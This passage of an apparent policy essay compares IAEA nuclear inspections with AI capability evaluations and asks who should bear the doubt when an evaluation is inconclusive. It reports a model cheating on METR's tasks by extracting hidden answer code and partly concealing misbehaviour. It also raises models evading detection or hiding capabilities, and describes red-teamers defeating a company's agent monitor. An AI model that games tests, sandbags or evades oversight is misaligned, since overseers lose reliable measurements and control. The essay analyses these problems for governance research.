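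Iraq was to blame for much of its difficulty because it had destroyed the weapons in secret. That was a good reason to keep the burden of persuasion on Iraq when the Council considered whether to end inspections or sanctions, but it did not make the weapons more likely to still exist. Blix kept the two points separate even after the invasion. In UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he repeats that missing items do not necessarily exist, but adds that without evidence the world could not be confident that the programmes had ended.

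### Syria: a refusal backed by physical evidence

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in September 2007. The following April, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was a military building unrelated to nuclear work. By then, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site.

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles had come from the Israeli bombs, but the IAEA thought this unlikely. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three other places that the agency thought might be connected with it.

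Syria's case only partly meets the conditions for a telling refusal. Syria controlled the debris and knew that it had to declare a reactor. Its duty to open military sites was less clear, because it had no Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA never requested a special inspection. A government whose neighbour has just bombed it also has an innocent reason to keep foreigners away from its other military sites. Syria's refusal to allow visits to those three sites is therefore close to the example in which 60% of compliant states would refuse.

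Clearing the ruins is better evidence against Syria. If the building had been an ordinary military one, its wreckage could have embarrassed Israel and ended the dispute, and the building was no longer a secret worth protecting. Syria could have had other reasons for clearing the site, but if its account was true, it is hard to explain why it so quickly removed the best evidence in its favour.

In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It relied on the building's size and features, a water supply that could have cooled a reactor, and the uranium particles. Syria's refusal to cooperate mattered less. If the physical evidence alone had justified an 80% probability that the building was a reactor, the kind of refusal that raises a 10% probability to 13% would have raised it only to 84%.

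In June, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The stated breach was building a reactor without declaring it and failing to provide its design. The Board thus decided what the building had been, although the inspectors had said only that it was "very likely" a reactor. In North Korea's case, the Board had based non-compliance on the refusal of access, without deciding what the hidden sites contained. "Very likely" is more than Carlson's balance of probabilities requires, but less than the Court required in *Corfu Channel*.

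The case therefore supports a limited use of refusal as evidence. A refusal can strengthen a conclusion that already has good physical evidence behind it, and it can explain why inspectors could not remove the remaining doubt. The case doesn't show that the refusal would have been enough without the images and the particles.

### South Korea: a breach with cooperation

South Korea had broken its reporting duties, but it came forward with information. In August 2004, it told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The agency also investigated the separation of plutonium in the early 1980s. Each experiment produced less than a gram of material. That November, the Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance.

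To apply the formula here, we have to specify which violation we mean. South Korea had just admitted that it had not reported everything, so its openness could only be evidence against something worse, such as a weapons programme. A government with such a programme would be less likely to draw attention to enrichment experiments and then help inspectors investigate them.

But the confession was partly prompted by South Korea's Additional Protocol, which had come into force earlier that year, giving inspectors wider access and requiring fuller declarations. A government that expected inspectors to find traces could have admitted to a small experiment first, even if it had more to hide. The confession is therefore weaker evidence than one made when discovery seemed unlikely.

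The access that followed probably mattered more, since it let inspectors check the account by examining equipment, taking samples and comparing the answers with the records. The IAEA has since drawn the broader conclusion for South Korea, which it could not have done while these questions were unresolved.

The Board might have been harder on a less popular government than South Korea, an American ally. Goldschmidt suspected that politics played some part. If it did, the decision shows less about how the Board values cooperation, but the cooperation is still evidence about South Korea. Treating a confession as harshly as a refusal would also give other governments less reason to report their own small undeclared experiments.

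### Why three cases cannot set the rates

These three histories are well-known disputes with different outcomes, not a random sample of requests for access, so no one can use them to estimate the 80%, 20% and 60% in the examples. Estimating how often compliant states refuse would also require data on the refusals that inspectors resolved quietly. Outsiders cannot examine cases such as the three refusals of 2019, because the IAEA did not name the states.

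Three cases would be too few even if they were a random sample. At 95% confidence, a rule for interpreting refusals that was right in all three could still be wrong up to 63% of the time.

The evidence about each outcome also differs. In Iraq, an occupying army and its experts could search the country. The 2011 verdict on Syria came from the same inspectors Syria had kept out, so it is not an independent check on their reasoning. In South Korea, the government's cooperation produced much of the evidence that cleared it of the more serious suspicion.

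This causes a bias that more cases of the same kind would not remove. An innocent state that keeps refusing may never be able to prove its innocence, so it is left out of any count of compliant states that refused. A violator that is never caught may also be left out of the count of violators that refused. The IAEA could reduce the problem by publishing how often states refuse access, what reasons they give, and what inspectors find if they get in later, without naming the states.

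## Why AI evaluations end without an answer and who bears the doubt now

An AI developer controls most of the evidence about its model, much as a state controls what inspectors can see of its nuclear sites. But AI evaluations often end without an answer even when the developer has cooperated, so anyone who wants to count an inconclusive result against the developer first has to find out what caused it.

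A capability evaluation tests whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer compares the result with a threshold, a level of capability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. OpenAI has thresholds called High and Critical for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for a model's ability to speed up AI research. An evaluation is inconclusive if the evidence does not show whether the model has reached the threshold.

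Evaluators face much the same difficulty as inspectors who check whether a state's declaration is complete. If a model carries out an attack, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack that ability or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

| Why there is no answer | What would help | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refused access or cut it short | The missing access | The developer |
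| The tests were too few or too easy | More tests, or harder ones | Whoever designs the tests |
| The model cheated or recognised the test | Better test environments, clearer scoring, different training | Evaluators and developer |
| The evaluators lacked time or skill | More people or a later deadline | Evaluators, unless the developer supplied the model late |

Only a refusal is clearly the developer's withholding.

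### Too few tests, or tests that are too easy

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 20% success rate on one kind of cyberattack, and the model fails all ten of its attempts. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (After n independent failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).) The evaluators can't rule out a rate above the threshold because they have run too few attempts, not because the developer has hidden anything. Ten more failures would lower the limit to 14%, which is below the threshold.

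A test can also be too easy. If a model solves every task, evaluators learn that it can do at least that much, but not how much more.

A developer's own evidence can also be too thin. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had written about the risks of automated AI research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Letting METR see more of the survey would not have enlarged the sample. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, just as a plant with poor scales may have lost no plutonium.

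### A model that cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks, using a figure called the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

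With METR's usual test setup, Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any earlier public model. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
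|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tests' reliable range |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The interval is so wide because METR excluded the cheating attempts and so had no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

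None of the methods shows what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, since a model that found a shortcut might also have managed the task itself. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it never did. If a policy had set a 40-hour threshold, Sol would have been below it on METR's standard estimate and above it on the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

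OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), so it would be unfair to treat this result as if OpenAI had refused access. OpenAI trained the model that cheated, but METR thinks its own prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless reached a judgement. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR had to rely partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating. OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the remaining doubt.

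### When the developer has the missing evidence

METR named one question about Sol's successors that more outside testing could not settle, which was whether a model that seemed to misbehave much less had improved or had learned to avoid detection. Sol had tried to hide some of its misbehaviour but had misbehaved fairly openly on the whole, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents that the company reported to METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

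METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot tell these apart, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". METR does not accuse OpenAI of refusing such access, and a limit on access counts as a refusal only if someone asked for more.

The problem already existed in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), of which METR was then a part, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC still needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training) before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities. Both steps depended on OpenAI, since only OpenAI had the model.

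In other cases the causes are mixed. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and noted that they lacked the wider access Anthropic had just announced for other METR staff. Readers should give such a review less weight than a full investigation, but they cannot tell how much of the limit came from Anthropic and how much from the time the reviewers had.

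Evaluators do not always need the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without any company involvement. These developers had published the models for others to download. If evaluators can run a model themselves, the developer's silence is less of an obstacle to finding out what the model can do. They would still need the developer's help to learn how the company monitors its own AI agents.

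### Developers that count doubt as a crossing

In each of the following cases, a developer could not rule out a dangerous capability and imposed the consequences on itself.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It worried that the model might help people with little training make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company's modelling suggested someone could try to make something like COVID with the model, and that this "might be possible".

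OpenAI did something similar that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A year later this wording had become ordinary. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" Sol and its two smaller sister models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. That word let OpenAI apply the safeguards without claiming that the models had the capability. But OpenAI stated plainly that none of the three reached High in self-improvement.

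The consequences were heavier for the model that became GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

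After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, explains that this means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company had therefore acted on its doubt 25 days before it reached this conclusion.

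Astra illustrates why a developer might want to act early, but it cannot show how often such suspicions are correct. A developer that has added the safeguards has little reason to find out whether it needed them.

In nuclear terms, "cannot rule out" is an inability to conclude, and the developer has accepted the burden of persuasion. It must show that the model is below the threshold or treat it as above. Treating it as above usually means stronger safeguards, not a public finding that the company did something wrong, so the practice is closer to withholding the broader conclusion from a state than to finding the state in non-compliance. It may even help a developer commercially, since a warning that a model is too capable also advertises the model.

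The main weakness is that the company under scrutiny also writes the rules. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, this was to include specific tests that would give early warning. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had a high-level threshold for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests, and it told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. It also said it had ruled out the model's need for ASL-4 safeguards. Outsiders could have judged that claim more easily with the tests Anthropic had originally promised.

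### Doubt that favours the developer

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, gives the company more room to continue while in doubt. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If so, Anthropic may still have to explain itself after an inconclusive evaluation, but it does not necessarily have to stop.

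Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how much the wording of a doubtful result can matter. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic told the public that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

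In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because its best estimate was below two and faster research is not in itself a catastrophe. But an early warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is certain. If Anthropic counts a near tie as "not yet", it gives itself the benefit of the doubt that the threshold should have removed. OpenAI had done the opposite with Astra that same month.

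METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in October put the acceleration at about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. The interval is too wide to show whether the true figure is above two. Two people could accept all of METR's evidence and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, depending on which side they thought should bear the doubt.

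### What European law presumes

The European Union has put part of this choice into law. Its AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model comes under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, without anyone having to test it first.

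Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the developer does not substantiate this argument, the Commission can reject it, and the model stays under the stricter rules. This is a rebuttable presumption that puts the burden of persuasion on the developer.

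The presumption depends on the scale of training, not on what the developer refused to show, so it is not an adverse inference. It is also a rough guide, because a model just below the line may be as capable as one just above it, especially if its developer used computing power more efficiently. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A rough guide is tolerable because the consequences are moderate. The developer must evaluate its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but may still sell it.

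Other articles deal with missing evidence. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to assess whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

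This resembles the IAEA's special inspection, but the European rule goes further in practice because the Commission can itself penalize a refusal.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation, ignores a request for information, or answers one with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

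The offence is therefore the refusal. As with the IAEA Board's finding against North Korea, the Commission can impose the fine without deciding that the model is dangerous. But an AI developer has better legal protection than a state facing the Board. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to say whether the threat of a fine makes developers more open, or how the Commission will treat a developer with a good reason to keep something secret.

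### What evaluators now get to see

Where the law doesn't require access, evaluators depend on what each developer agrees to. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents without redactions, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider trial in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, with access to the raw chain of thought, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

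The companies could not veto METR's public report, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the trial without METR disclosing its departure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an absent company refused to take part, left partway through, or was never invited.

METR also disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it depends on the companies for access. An IAEA inspector has an advantage because the state has already signed an agreement to admit him.

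For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI required METR to sign a confidentiality agreement and approved the text before publication. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR's conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

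The companies promised more that autumn. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with wide access. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with external auditors or evaluators.

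Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

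Anthropic plans three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. The evaluators may challenge these in public.
- At the highest level, which only METR has reached, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

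Evaluators at the upper levels can say publicly that Anthropic removed something and that they disagree, without revealing what it was. Readers can then distinguish a gap that Anthropic created from one the evaluators never tried to fill. At the lowest level, readers may not learn of the gap at all. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and Reuters reported that experts saw this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

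On 5 November, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its largest published investigation of Anthropic so far. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

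Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. A company with nothing to hide about safety would also want to protect such details, so by the odds formula the redactions are weak evidence against Anthropic. METR still had access to the evidence, so Anthropic had met much of its burden of production towards the evaluator, but little towards the public, which has to trust METR's reading.

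McCandlish added that this assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. The assessment therefore cannot show how well the embedded team's new rights work in practice.

The closest published example at OpenAI is narrower. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal system for catching misbehaving AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to a summary METR published on 22 October. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. Such a visit can reveal weaknesses in a monitoring system, but it gives outsiders much less than the continuing access to a company's decisions that Altman promised to match.

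## Should unresolved AI evaluations count against the party withholding access

Unresolved doubts about a model already count against some AI developers, either under their own policies or under European law. An international agreement would need its own rule for such doubts, because governments that distrust each other would not let the party under examination choose the rule. A laboratory run jointly by several countries would also need one if one member held evidence that the others wanted.

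Suppose the members of such an agreement set a threshold for dangerous capability. An evaluation of one member's model ends without showing whether it has crossed the threshold, and the member has withheld something the evaluators asked for. The agreement could deal with this in three ways.

| Rule | What follows from the open question | Closest IAEA route |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The member carries on unless someone shows that its model crossed the threshold | A yearly evaluation that stays open, without an accusation |
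| Presumption | The others treat the model as over the threshold until the member gives sufficient evidence that it is not | A report under paragraph 19, which the Board can make without proof of diversion |
| Breach | The refusal violates the agreement, whatever the model can do | A non-compliance finding under Article XII.C, as after North Korea's refusal in 1993 |

The parallels are loose. A state with an open evaluation loses the broader conclusion, so the IAEA's version has some effect. But paragraph 19 does not let the Board treat the state as if it had diverted nuclear material. A true presumption would go further and be closer to the default that Goldschmidt proposed for reports on particular states.

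The no-effect rule leaves the burden of persuasion on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, while a presumption moves it to the member. The breach rule enforces the burden of production without settling what the model can do. An agreement could therefore penalize a refusal, presume the model is dangerous, or do both.

### What the proposed agreements provide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². A technical body would coordinate verification under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and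 China.

The draft counts doubt against a party that needs permission. Under Article IV, the technical body may deny a training run if its staff do not get sufficient access to the data. It can also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Article VII is stricter. If the technical body thinks current methods cannot give sufficient assurance about how AI chips are being used, the owner has to switch the chips off, even if the owner has cooperated fully and the problem is the limits of the inspectors' tools.

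The draft is much less clear about suspected violations. Under Article X, a party can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site if there is credible information about dangerous AI work there. If the Council approves, the country must grant access within 24 hours. No article specifies what a refusal would prove, or who would then bear the burden of persuasion. Since access is compulsory, a refusal would presumably be a breach, but the draft does not state this explicitly.

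Article XI gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concerns and five days to clarify. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII lets parties take "protective actions", including military attacks on AI hardware, when there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The draft does not specify whether a refused inspection counts as such evidence, which is a serious omission given that the consequences could include bombing.

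The draft does contain one explicit presumption. Under Article II, unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". As with the removal of nuclear material "for purposes unknown", a party gains nothing by keeping quiet about its purpose. But the presumption applies only after someone establishes that the party exceeded the limits, so it does not help when lack of access prevents anyone from finding out.

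Another problem is that the Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Other parties would have no such veto unless they joined the Council. A rule on refused inspections would therefore bind the two leading AI powers only when they consented.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses both the presumption rule and the breach rule in a footnote. It says that a refusal to cooperate "could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation", and that an agreement could also define refusal as a procedural violation. It cites nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent for the presumption, but the IAEA Board's decisions on North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 fit the breach rule better.

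*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Prover", which tries to show that it is complying, and a "Verifier", which draws inferences from all the available information. Those roles give the Prover much of the burden of producing evidence, but they don't settle who loses if that evidence falls short.

They also think that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, since joint institutions tend to show their members how they use members' contributions. Refused access should therefore be a smaller problem for work done inside a joint laboratory than for work members do outside it.

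### How auditors treat missing evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules for this situation. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's edition of an international standard, distinguishes accounts that auditors know to be wrong from accounts they could not check. A problem is "pervasive" if, for example, it could affect a large part of the accounts.

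| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Auditors issue an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when they cannot give an opinion. A disclaimer corresponds to the IAEA being unable to reach a conclusion.

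The standard also separates three causes of missing evidence. The first is circumstances beyond the company's control, such as the destruction of its records. The second is the nature or timing of the audit, for instance when the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the stock count. The third is a limit imposed by management, such as keeping the auditor away from the count.

If management limits the audit in a way that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask it to remove the limit. If it refuses, the auditor takes the matter to those who oversee management and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw or, where that is not possible, issue a disclaimer. The refusal may also change the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. But missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion,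 even when management caused the gap.

Refusing access still hurts the company, because it doesn't get the clean opinion that lenders and investors want, and the auditor has to publish the reason. Before publishing, the auditor explains the planned wording to those in charge of the company, which gives them a chance to supply more information.

AI evaluators could adopt much of this procedure, including the rules on reporting departures. An auditor who stops acting for an Irish company generally has to notify IAASA within a month and give the reason. In METR's trial with four AI developers, by contrast, a company could leave without METR disclosing it. A duty to report such departures would take little work and reveal no technical secrets.

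After a disclaimer, investors can decide whether to buy the company's shares, but people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no similar choice. An AI agreement therefore also needs a rule about what the developer may do with the model while the evaluation is unresolved.

### The case for a presumption

The main argument for a presumption against a developer that withholds access is that the developer controls the evidence. It holds the training logs and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work), and employs the people who know what happened. It can usually supply evidence more easily than outsiders can reconstruct it.

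This control is not complete, however. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify what a country does with large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on hardware built into the chips or attached to them, and the others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Evaluators who are refused access could try some of these first, as auditors try alternative procedures. But the hardware methods still need substantial research before they are secure against a determined state, and interviews depend on whether staff can lie convincingly. For now, the developer's control remains a good reason to require the developer to produce evidence. Control alone does not shift the burden of proof, though, as the *Corfu Channel* judgment held for territory.

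A second argument is that members should not benefit from refusing a test. Under the no-effect rule, a member whose model has crossed the threshold does best by refusing the test that would reveal it. A penalty deters refusal only if it exceeds what the member gains by hiding the result. A member that expects its model to bring in €5 billion will not open its files to avoid a €600 million fine. Under a presumption, it would have to treat the model as over the threshold anyway, so it would gain little by hiding the result.

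But a rival could exploit such a presumption by making demands it expects the member to refuse, then using the refusals to stop the member's work. The rule therefore has to limit demands as well as refusals.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that evaluators, or someone who hacks them, could steal the weights. A thief with a copy could run the model and train it further, and the developer could not get the copy back. Article XIII of the MIRI draft bars parties from getting access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The draft does not explain which provision would apply to a checkpoint, so a third country would have good reason to hesitate to hand one over.

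The usual reply is to let evaluators test the model without taking a copy. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. In one design from the 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, tests can run privately in a data centre that both sides have checked. But they judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, and that about five years of serious effort could make this possible. A presumption should therefore not penalise a member for declining a safe test that is not yet available.

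Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace technology that is not ready. But until better tools exist, more of the innocent members will refuse such intrusive access, so a refusal will be weaker evidence of a violation.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem, though usually a smaller one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the 2025 report, notes that a scheme suitable for traffic data may be impractical for the Coca-Cola formula. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence and what they may publish, but not a good reason to withhold it from everyone, particularly if the developer already lets outside evaluators see comparable material.

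Excessive demands are easier to control. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and only on credible information. Similar limits could apply to requests for models and logs. A rival could still make some hostile requests, but it would have to choose them more carefully.

Another objection is that members would vote according to their alliances. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the choice of who verifies as a compromise between political acceptability, security risks and the need for justified confidence. Technical staff can also be partisan, especially if rival governments appoint them. But an agreement can reduce the scope for bias by giving a neutral panel narrow factual questions, such as whether the member received a valid request and refused it. It is much easier to give a political answer to the question of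 whether governments "have confidence" in the member, the ground the IAEA Board used against Iran in 2005.

Finally, developers, like states, cannot prove a negative, so a presumption that lasted until they did would never end. A member should therefore be able to rebut the presumption by giving the access it owed. If the tests are still inconclusive after that, the members may have other reasons for caution, but they can no longer blame the inconclusive result on the refusal.

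In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress that "absolute, 100 percent verification" did not exist, even for the missile treaty he was defending. An AI agreement would also have to accept some uncertainty.

### What does not carry over from uranium

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of the IAEA's methods could be applied to AI. The material balance is among the hardest to adapt. It relies on stolen uranium leaving a shortfall, and copying a model's weights leaves none because the original stays in place. Inspectors also cannot add up the capabilities of a country's models and compare the total with its declaration.

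The nearest counterpart is compute accounting, a term used by Baker and colleagues. Inspectors would estimate how much work a data centre's chips could have done, for example from their electricity use, and check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. This could reveal an undeclared training run, but only if the estimate is precise enough.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed. A data centre running 10,000 of them at 40% of that speed would perform about 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days. A 10% error in the accounts could hide 10²⁴ calculations, enough for a training run at the MIRI draft's absolute limit. A 1% error could still hide a run ten times the size at which approval becomes compulsory. The problem is the same at the large plutonium plant, where a small percentage error could conceal enough plutonium for a bomb.

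Even a perfect count of calculations would not show what a model can do. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ calculations could achieve what once took nine times as many. An AI agreement would therefore have to keep revising its limits, whereas the IAEA can keep the same significant quantity for decades because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink.

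AI evaluators also know less about their own errors than inspectors at a nuclear plant do. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. OpenAI had not caused that problem by refusing access, so the result gives no reason to presume anything against it. Members could still treat a model cautiously when tests are inconclusive, but they should call this a precaution and not hold the result against the developer.

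### A refused checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, five countries run an AI laboratory together and let each member train models at its own site. They agree that no member may take a model past a certain level of skill at cyberattacks without the others' consent.

One member gives the evaluators query access, which lets them set the model tasks and read its answers. The model fails the hardest tasks. It may lack the skill, or later training may have taught it not to show that skill. To find out, the evaluators ask for a checkpoint from halfway through training. The member refuses because a thief could use the checkpoint to build a copy of the model.

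Under the no-effect rule, training continues. The evaluators may try other tests or interview staff, but the member has no reason to grant access. Nobody loses anything if its model is below the threshold, but if the model is above it, the refusal has hidden that, and the other four members may also refuse when they are evaluated.

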